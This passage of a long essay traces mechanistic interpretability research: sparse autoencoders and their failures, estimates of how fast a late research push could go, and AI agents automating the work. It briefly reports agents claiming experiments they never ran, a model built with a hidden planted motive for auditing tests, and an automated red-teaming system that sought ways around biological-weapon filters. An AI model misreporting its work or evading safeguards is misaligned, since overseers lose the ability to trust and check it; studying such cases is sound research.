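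Computing power was a constraint at this stage. The amount needed to train an SAE grows with the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, so training ten times as many features for ten times as many steps takes 100 times as much. Anthropic's April 2024 update describes many small training runs that the team used to predict how best to divide a larger compute budget between features and steps.

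A lack of suitable models did little to delay the invention of the methods. Anthropic published its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet two months after releasing the model in March 2024, and its attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after releasing that model in October 2024. Other researchers had already developed the main ideas on GPT-2 and Pythia. Newer models made the results more interesting because there was more to find in them. Automated labelling, however, did have to wait for models that could write good descriptions.

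### Researchers and money

The field was very small for most of these five years. Anthropic hired ten people for interpretability during 2023, so most of the 17 people on its team in April 2024 must have joined after the theory of superposition was developed.

| Date | Group | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | Active researchers on circuits projects | about 10 |
| April 2024 | Anthropic's interpretability team | 17 |
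| April 2024 | Full-time positions in the whole field | about 50 |
| Mid-2024 | Anthropic's interpretability team | 18, with at least 7 more posts open |
| 2025 | Researchers in the whole field | hundreds |
| 2025 | Full-time equivalents in pragmatic interpretability | 30 to 60 |

The first row is Olah's count, and the next three are Anthropic's. "Hundreds" is Wiblin's figure and probably includes students and people who work on interpretability part of the time. The last row is an estimate from *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) and covers only research that applies simple tools to concrete safety problems. The field clearly grew several times over, but the rows count different things, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

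The field also spread beyond a few companies. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) had 29 authors from nearly 20 organizations, including universities in the United States, Britain, Israel and Australia. Training programmes became another way to enter the field. Two important results of 2026, natural language autoencoders and the studies of single neurons, came from people in Anthropic's Fellows Program.

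Large private investment came only after the fifth step, so it can't have affected the pace of the five. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding, and its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors. In February 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Not all of this money pays for basic research. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes a platform for customers who want to train and monitor models, and a project that used a biological model to find markers of Alzheimer's disease.

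By November 2026 the price had risen again. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders spoke to Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their company's AI had caused security breaches. That month OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also named Goodfire, Transluce and two other organizations as part of a programme in which outside groups evaluate OpenAI's models and safeguards on site. Such arrangements could give researchers outside the large companies access to the newest models, which money alone does not buy.

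### Many teams on one method

The surge of work on SAEs after *Towards Monosemanticity* is the best test of what adding researchers can do. In 2024 and early 2025, groups at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and small nonprofits worked on the same method and could read each other's results within days.

Much of this work changed the SAE itself. Three variants took different approaches to shrinkage, where the original penalty makes the SAE underestimate feature activations. A fourth addressed another fault.

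| Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the k largest entries of f for each token and sets the rest to zero |
| Gated | Uses one calculation to decide whether a feature is active and another to estimate its strength |
| JumpReLU | Gives each feature a threshold, and leaves values above it unchanged |
| Matryoshka | Requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest |

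JumpReLU, TopK and gated SAEs are three solutions to the same problem. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, a feature with an activation of 2 stays at 2, and one with an activation of 0.3 becomes 0. A TopK SAE that keeps one entry would give the same result. A gated SAE penalizes only the decision about whether a feature is active. Researchers had already published TopK autoencoders by 2014.

Matryoshka SAEs address feature absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Training can reduce the penalty by adding "begins with S" to the snake feature's direction and leaving the general feature inactive on "snake". Someone who reads the general feature would then think that "snake" doesn't begin with S. A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries of increasing size m and adds up their errors:

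error = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m features. The smallest dictionary may have no room for a snake feature, so its general feature has to respond to "snake" as well.

Groups also shared their tools. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope offered hundreds of trained SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so researchers didn't have to train their own. SAEBench, a set of standard tests, let people compare SAE designs on tasks such as removing a chosen kind of knowledge from a model.

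Some of the effort was duplication. In June 2024 the programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had announced 16 million features from GPT-4 a few weeks after Anthropic made a similar announcement about Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI's result didn't lead the field to a new idea, but it made Anthropic's more credible, because a different company had found the same thing in a different model with a different kind of SAE.

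Researchers could do this work in parallel because they agreed on a score, which was reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Anyone could invent a variant and show that it beat the last one. Anthropic's team generally welcomed any change that lowered its loss by at least 1%, but acknowledged that it had not dealt with the difference between a low loss and what it actually wanted.

### How long the faults took to find

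In February 2025, Kantamneni and Engels tested whether SAE features made better probes than simple baselines under difficult conditions, such as when training examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. The features did not consistently beat the baselines. SAEs had also seemed good at exposing faulty data and accidental patterns in it, but simpler methods did about as well. Newer SAEs had reduced reconstruction error, and a low error was supposed to mean that an SAE had found the concepts a model uses. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, suggested that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness.

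A month later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published their own test, in which they trained probes to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They expected probes that used SAE features to do well on requests that differed from those in training, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation vector.

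The training set had 4,046 requests. Some of the harmful ones contained jailbreaks, instructions meant to get around a model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones quoted harmful text but asked only how many words it contained. The group then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from other sources, with new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless requests look harmful.

Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new requests. A probe using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features could, and it worked on similar requests but did distinctly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

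The group also trained an ordinary linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each vector, and it too did worse on the new requests than a probe trained on the original vector. The SAE had therefore discarded some of the relevant information, so choosing better features would not have solved the whole problem. The group did find SAEs useful for cleaning the data, because the features revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples.

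Smith and colleagues did not think one bad result was conclusive, but they gave it more weight because other groups had reported similar failures in steering models and removing knowledge from them, and clear successes were rare. Their team gave SAE research a lower priority, and they speculated that the field had over-invested in it.

A third group of doubts concerns the automated scores. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study of randomly initialized transformers, compared trained Pythia models with copies that had random weights. A language model labeled 100 features from each SAE. A judge then saw texts with some words marked and had to decide from the label whether the marks were in the right places. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the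 trained and random versions overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

But the features of the trained and random models were not alike. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to one token has H = 0, and one that responds equally to eight has H = log 8, or about 2.1. In the trained models, H rose in later layers, as one would expect if features became more abstract. In the random models it did not. The SAEs were therefore finding some of what the models had learned, and the usual scores couldn't show it.

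The doubts continued into 2026, when *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested four modern SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. This can happen if, for instance, a few common features account for most of the variance and the SAE finds only those. In 2022, Sharkey's group had recovered almost all the features in its own artificial data, which encouraged others to try the method.

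### Whether more people brought the next idea sooner

The gaps between steps did not shrink as the field grew. After the first gap, they lasted 9, 13 and 17 months. This is weak evidence that extra people didn't help, because there are only three such gaps and the later steps included much larger experiments.

The record looks better when measured from one idea to the next. Transcoder circuits came only about eight months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. JumpReLU, one of the SAE variants, was also useful in the next step, Anthropic's cross-layer transcoder. The larger community probably did make attribution graphs arrive sooner, although nobody can say by how much.

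The wide use of sparse autoencoders almost certainly helped researchers find their faults sooner. Google DeepMind published its negative results 17 months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. By contrast, the circuits team found its only example of superposition in a circuit in 2019, and Cammarata reported seven years later that no later neuron used the combination. The comparison is rough, but someone is more likely to check a method that many people use.

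Those 17 months could still have been shorter. Linear probes were familiar and needed little compute, so researchers could have compared SAEs with them as soon as they had SAEs for a capable model. Google DeepMind wrote in December 2025 that, in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, its team had learned little about whether SAEs could give an interpretable account of any activation. The team had measured progress by reconstruction error and sparsity, and thought it would have moved much faster if it had used practical tasks instead. The choice of what to measure may have mattered as much here as the number of people.

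The many researchers working on SAEs were slower to compare SAE features fairly with neurons, and the first such comparison appeared in November 2025. Smith and colleagues suggest why so many chose the same method, writing that the investment made most sense if SAEs could transform everything else in interpretability. That was a reasonable bet for each researcher, but it meant that most of the field's added labour explored one idea.

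Exploring one idea thoroughly can produce useful results even if the idea is wrong. In Anthropic's April 2024 update, Tom Henighan compared superposition to caloric, the weightless fluid that scientists once thought was heat. Sadi Carnot used caloric theory to analyse steam engines in 1824, and his results helped lead to the second law of thermodynamics about thirty years later. Henighan thought the superposition hypothesis might well be disproved but still be useful. SAEs have had some success at finding things nobody was looking for. Google DeepMind credits them with showing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing, and with helping researchers extract a hidden goal. But it concluded that researchers who already know what they are looking for do better to build a dataset and study that target directly.

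## How much could be done in a late push

A late push would have plenty of money and people but little calendar time. How far it could have compressed the five steps depends on how much of the work researchers had to do in order. Soares's toy model gives only a minimum time, set by the longest indivisible piece. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives an estimate for work that is partly serial. If s is the share of the original time that went into serial work, and N is the factor by which effort increases, then the serial part takes as long as before and the rest takes 1/N as long:

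speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

The table applies this to the 60 months between *Zoom In* and the attribution graphs.

| Serial share s | Serial months | Other months | Total with 10 times the effort | Total with unlimited effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 48 | 12 | 49 | 48 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 33 | 30 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 48 | 17 | 12 |

If s is 0.8, ten times the effort shortens five years of work by about eleven months, and adding still more effort can save only about one more month. If s is 0.2, ten times the effort shortens the five years to less than a year and a half.

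### Three readings of the same history

A value of 0.8 fits the view that each step needed the one before it and that researchers spent most of each gap on thinking that nobody could have hurried. It leaves 12 months of work that could have been split among more people. Most of that would be the nine months spent mostly on improving transcoder circuits and applying them to a commercial model, and the rest would be the data engineering of 2023. The record is evidence against this view, because neither the theory of superposition nor sparse autoencoders (SAEs) turned out to be a technical prerequisite for what followed.

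A value of 0.5 fits the view that the new ideas took time to develop, even where a different idea would have worked. Four people spent about a year on the transformer framework. The theory of superposition followed nine months after that, and transcoder circuits came about eight months after *Towards Monosemanticity*. Together these periods total 29 months. The other 31 months went into work that more people could have finished sooner, such as building tools, testing several approaches to superposition and training larger dictionaries.

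The figure is 0.2 only if we count technical prerequisites alone. The attribution graphs needed the mathematics of the framework, which took one year of work, a fifth of the total. Researchers could then have gone straight to circuits made of neurons or transcoder features.

This last reading relies on hindsight. A team in 2021 could not have known which steps to skip, and the best measurements of 2022 would have led it to distrust neurons. For a team without that knowledge, 0.5 seems more realistic. None of the three values counts the years Olah spent looking for an approach that worked before *Zoom In*. If a late push required a new approach, it might need years like those too.

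### Where the formula fails

Amdahl's law assumes that extra effort leaves the serial part unchanged, which is reasonable for a computer program but not for a research team. Anthropic published two other large studies between the framework and the theory of superposition. A second team could have started on the theory in January 2022. More people could also have tested assumptions sooner, since nobody rechecked one supposed example of superposition for seven years.

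The formula also assumes a single route. Suppose that any given approach has an even chance of taking two years or six. One team working on one approach should expect to need four years. Three teams on three independent approaches will all be slow only one time in eight, so the expected time until the first success is

⅞ × 2 + ⅛ × 6 = 2.5 years.

The gain comes entirely from the three teams trying different approaches, since none of them works faster than before. It disappears if all three choose the same approach, as most of the field did with SAEs in 2024.

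Other errors make the formula overestimate what a late push could achieve. It assumes that the divisible work can be split without loss, but new recruits need training, and groups sometimes duplicate each other's results. A tenfold increase in spending therefore produces less than a tenfold increase in useful effort.

### Researchers who do not stack

Soares was more pessimistic about adding people than his toy model suggests. He thought that alignment researchers mostly fail to "stack", his term for a team four times as large finishing in about a quarter of the time. In his experience, a newcomer with enough vision to lead research starts a new direction instead of joining an existing one. For example, he saw no synergy between the programmes of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent alignment researchers.

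In Soares's simplest version, every such vision would succeed after 30 years of study, so ten more visionaries would add ten programmes that each take 30 years. He thought that assistants and good support might double one leader's speed, which would still leave 15 years. He had tried several ways to get leading researchers to combine their efforts, without success. He added that real paths differ in length, so extra people help at least a little, for the same reason as in the example with three teams.

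Interpretability researchers have combined their work better than this. Many groups improved SAEs by building on each other's variants. More recently, Anthropic's researchers published the Jacobian lens in July 2026. Others soon improved it in the early layers with the R-lens, which changes how the method calculates gradients. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey had built that improvement into their own version, which recovered the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens.

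Alignment research usually lacks this kind of feedback. Kidd (2023) wrote in the memo *Parallelizing AI alignment research* that it has little "ground truth" compared with ordinary science, and named mechanistic interpretability as a possible exception. People can build on a stranger's result if they can check it on a public model within hours.

But in both examples the central idea already existed, and Soares was concerned with the earlier stage, when somebody has to find it. Some of the history supports him, since the framework took a year of conversations. The five years between the first report of neuron 55 and the toy model of superposition are weaker evidence of how long the thinking takes, because hardly anyone was working on the question for most of that time.

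### Amodei's race

In April 2025, a month after the attribution graphs came out, Amodei said he wanted interpretability to become an "MRI for AI", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults in a leading model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. He would "bet strongly" on reaching that point within 5 to 10 years, so between 2030 and 2035. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

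He proposed speeding up interpretability research and slowing the development of powerful AI. More researchers would get the scan working sooner, and he thought the new circuit results had "opened up many directions in parallel". Export controls on advanced chips would give the United States and its allies a lead over China, and they could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He believed a lead of one or two years could decide whether the scan worked in time. If China caught up, he expected competition to make any slowdown impossible.

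Amdahl's law gives a rough way to check this. His essay came out 32 months before the end of 2027, and a two-year lead spent entirely on waiting would extend that to 56 months. The table shows how much the effort would have to increase for the work to finish in time.

| Time needed at the 2025 level of effort | Serial share | Effort needed to finish by the end of 2027 | Effort needed with two extra years |
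|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.2 | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 15 times | 1.2 times |
| 5 years | 0.8 | impossible | 1.5 times |
| 10 years | 0.2 | 12 times | 3 times |
| 10 years | 0.5 | impossible | impossible |
| 10 years | 0.8 | impossible | impossible |

Amodei's claim about the lead holds up well if the job takes five years. Two extra years then matter more than almost any amount of hiring, especially when the work is highly serial. If the job takes ten years, two extra years are enough only when most of the work is divisible. The calculation is somewhat unfair to Amodei, because he based his forecast on the field's "current trajectory", which probably included some growth. He also didn't see the race as all or nothing, since each advance lets developers diagnose more of a model's problems.

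His forecast for AI has changed little. In January 2026 he expected AI to be as capable as all humans within two years (Fortune, 2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports that in November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. This gives its researchers longer to examine a model before the public can use it. But a pause in releases doesn't by itself stop anyone, including Anthropic, from developing stronger models.

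### Where the 2027 goal stands

Amodei's essay also set Anthropic the target that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. If that means the start of 2027, the deadline is less than a month away.

Anthropic has made progress towards the 2027 goal. In the October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, Anthropic wrote that interpretability had become an important part of how it assesses a model's alignment, and that all its recent system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, include interpretability evidence. However, the current roadmap does not include that goal. In the same update, Anthropic retired its main alignment goal in its existing form while it considers which goals are most useful.

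In December, Lindsey described the team's current work as monitoring models for misaligned thoughts that they don't express, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and doing basic research on how models think and generalize. The first two are close to what Amodei wanted from a scan, even though the team has moved away from complete explanations.

Reliability is the difficult part of the goal. The best public evidence is the test in which AI agents without the training data usually missed a motive planted in a model, even when they had a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The model was designed to be hard to audit, so the agents' failure rate isn't an estimate of how many ordinary problems Anthropic misses. But it suggests that the company is unlikely to meet the goal in the next few weeks and would need rapid progress to meet it by the end of 2027.

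### What a late start can save

The first argument for a late push is that much was already available. Sparse coding and causal mediation, for example, were decades old or nearly so when interpretability researchers took them up. A large team could have assigned people to search neighbouring fields for techniques like these. This work is easy to divide because the searches can run in parallel.

Parallel discoveries, such as those of RelP and the NLA, also suggest that more than one group could find the answer once capable models existed and people were asking the right question. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Chalnev's independent version of the NLA also pairs a verbalizer with a reconstructor and trains them with reinforcement learning after a supervised start. A late push would start with capable models and the right question already in place.

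A late push would also have better models to study, since newer ones may have clearer neurons. But this trend may not continue. If Olah was right in 2019 that models' concepts become increasingly alien beyond human level, researchers who wait for the models that are easiest to interpret may find that the dangerous ones are harder to interpret.

The best argument for waiting is that early researchers may work on the wrong problem, which was Ord's point about nearsightedness. Cammarata distinguishes "rapid normal science" on a network's own neurons and circuits from interpretability that begins by training a second model to untangle the network. If he is right that the field turned to the second approach by mistake, someone starting in 2026 could avoid much of that effort.

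Amodei now makes a similar argument about alignment research in general. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he wrote in September 2026 that studying the alignment risks of 2023 models felt like trying to learn human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He meant that those models could not act as coherent agents or deceive people. The comparison suits research on deception better than it suits interpretability. Biologists learned a great deal about human genes from bacteria. Similarly, Anthropic worked out how attention heads move information in two-layer models and used the same mathematics on Claude 3.5 Haiku more than three years later.

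### People who can lead

Kidd's memo is the most direct case for doing more alignment research in parallel. His first reason was that AI might arrive before existing teams had enough serial time. He also wanted a portfolio of approaches that would not all fail for the same reason, as in the example with three teams. Finally, he thought existing organizations should stay small because they lose focus when they outgrow their ability to manage research, so growth would have to come from new groups.

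New groups need leaders, and Kidd thought the shortage of them was the main bottleneck. Courses can train research engineers in large numbers, since many people can teach machine learning. Far fewer people can choose a problem, explain why solving it would reduce the danger, and change direction when a new kind of model appears. Kidd noted that Redwood Research had shrunk partly because it could not find or train enough research managers. By contrast, when one researcher joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute during a long hiring freeze, the institute immediately hired five people to work with him.

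In Amdahl's terms, engineers shorten the part of a project that can be divided among people, while leaders allow a field to try several routes. Kidd thought mentoring was the best way to produce leaders quickly, because a mentor can pass on unwritten knowledge and steer people away from predictable mistakes. Interpretability offers some support for this view, since a member of Anthropic's Fellows Program invented the original NLA method.

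This limits how late a push can start. A funder can buy chips in the last year, but the mentors have to be there already, and they learned what they know by doing earlier research, including some that turned out to be unnecessary.

### Copies, speed and waiting

AI systems could do some of this work themselves, and could speed it up by working in larger numbers or by thinking faster. A thousand copies of a model can describe a thousand neurons at once, but they don't shorten a chain of reasoning in which each thought depends on the last. A model that thinks at five times human speed can shorten that chain. Neither more copies nor faster thinking makes a training run finish sooner.

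To separate these effects, take the case where s is 0.5 and suppose that the 30 serial months consist of 20 months of thinking and 10 months of waiting for experiments. The split is invented, but 10 months is about what 30 rounds of experiments would take at ten days each. If k is the speed of serial thinking compared with a person's, then

time = 20/k + 10 + 30/N months.

| Effort N | Thinking speed k | Time in months |
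|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 33 |
| 100 | 1 | 30.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 17 |
| 100 | 5 | 14.3 |

Going from ten to a hundred times the effort saves less than three months, while thinking five times as fast saves 16 months. After that, most of the time is spent waiting for experiments, so only shorter experiments or fewer rounds of them would help much.

Interpretability is better suited to a late push than many sciences because its experiments can be quick. The open NLA and the 2021 dictionary for BERT each took only days to train. Many of the neuron experiments need no training, because they only run the model and change some activations. Unlike a biologist who has to wait for cells to grow, an interpretability researcher can often shorten an experiment by buying more chips, up to the point where the remaining computation has to happen in order.

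### A limit on useful copies

The effort N in these formulas can't grow without limit either. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, published by the research group Epoch AI, points out that two factories can make twice as many goods, while two teams that write the same paper have produced only one useful paper. More researchers speed up progress only if somebody can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this "parallelization technology", with software for coordinating teams of AI agents as an example. In simplified form,

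effective effort = the smaller of (research effort available) and (research effort that can usefully work at once).

If a field can absorb only 20 times its present effort, a thousandfold increase saves no more time than a twentyfold one. In the 60-month example with s at 0.5, both give 31.5 months.

Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and experiment logs. He thinks this could produce a large but finite one-time jump in how many can work together.

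This similarity is also a weakness, because copies of one model tend to share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In the example of three teams with three approaches, the whole gain would disappear if the copies all favoured the same approach. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones, but says they are much less diverse now.

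His analysis is mainly about how fast AI research could accelerate, which determines how much time a late push would have. If the ability to use more AI researchers grows at least as fast as their number, the usual prediction of an explosion in AI progress holds. If it grows more slowly but still faster than the technology as a whole, the explosion happens later. If it grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the rate of progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. In the slower cases, interpretability researchers would have more calendar time for their serial work.

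Nobody has tested which case applies. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. Interpretability researchers could run the same test with the task of finding a planted motive, which would show directly how much a late push could gain from more agents.

### What agents have done so far

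For several years, researchers have used AI for parts of interpretability work. MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems* describes an early "automated interpretability agent" that planned and ran tests on other networks instead of only summarizing examples a person had collected.

By 2026 agents at Goodfire were writing descriptions of neurons and composing texts to test them. In Shone and Dunlap's safety study, a Claude agent chose some of the neurons to use as detectors, based on the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. They compared neurons before and after this training and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge without removing it. This result is useful for safety, and the agent contributed to it by selecting neurons.

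*Automated Interpretability And Feature Discovery In Language Models With Agents* (2026) gives agents a larger role. In one loop, an agent proposes competing explanations of a feature and writes prompts that could distinguish between them. In another, an agent writes sets of prompts, links activation vectors that lie close together, and looks for features that separate the resulting groups. Agents can therefore suggest what to investigate as well as describe what somebody else has found.

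Automated explanations contain mistakes that resemble earlier human ones. *automating interpretability with agents* examined automated explanations of 50 features and found some too narrow and others too broad. It attributes these errors to pipelines that use only the strongest activations and never test weaker ones or near misses. Some features were also easier to explain by the next token they predict than by the text so far, and Shone and Dunlap later explained the "John" neuron the same way.

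Invented results are a more serious problem. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk from November 2025, reports that agents claimed to have tested a component by removing it when their code contained no such experiment. The speaker's system checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings extend to new cases. But AI does this checking too, and he knew of no good way to verify its checks. Agents have become much more capable since then. Still, if they produce 200 results a day and people can review only 20, doubling the number of agents won't increase the number of reviewed results until somebody finds a trustworthy way to automate the review.

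### Known methods and new concepts

Agents have done best where success is easy to measure. In 2026, Anthropic built an automated system that looks for ways around the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons. The company compared the system's results on eight questions and three generations of filter with those of outside experts competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the experts took weeks or months.

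Another Anthropic project gave agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that the agents proposed their own ideas, ran the experiments and outperformed human researchers. This is the clearest evidence from 2026 that agents can do more in alignment than follow instructions. But people chose the problem and the score, and that kind of choice is what went wrong with SAEs. Thousands of agents told in 2024 to lower reconstruction error would probably have succeeded within weeks, but the score would not have shown that ordinary probes worked better.

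*Prospects for Alignment Automation* argues that interpretability is likely to be among the easier parts of alignment to automate, because computers can check some of its progress. It expects automation to help less with research on whether a model seeks power or accepts correction, where nobody has an equally clear test. Goodfire's *you and your research agent* is more optimistic about computing power. It predicts "scaling laws" for interpretability, under which a given amount of computing power would produce a predictable gain in understanding. Such laws would make most of the remaining work divisible, but they would also require a measure of understanding that is harder to game than reconstruction error was.

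According to the published accounts, people came up with the main new ideas in interpretability in 2026, such as NLAs and Cammarata's rereading of the early circuits. Agents then did much of the auditing and describing that those ideas made possible. They may also have had a larger share in the ideas than the author lists suggest, because those lists don't show how much a model contributed to a conversation. Still, the public record shows much more clearly that agents reduced the formula's divisible work than that they reduced its 20 months of thinking.

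This could change quickly. Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including AI research teams. Systems that good could presumably supply concepts as well. But they would arrive at the same time as the danger the push is meant to address, so researchers would be relying on AI labour before establishing that they could trust it. Using groups of agents may make this worse, since another study on the same Anthropic blog found that groups produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

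One way around the problem would be to have older, better-understood models examine newer ones. In *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, tsogt argues that weaker models can interpret stronger ones because different models come to represent the world in similar ways, and illustrates this with a party game in which players describe a secret word using a vocabulary of only 33 words. Developers could test the idea more directly by planting motives in a strong model and measuring how often successively weaker models find them.
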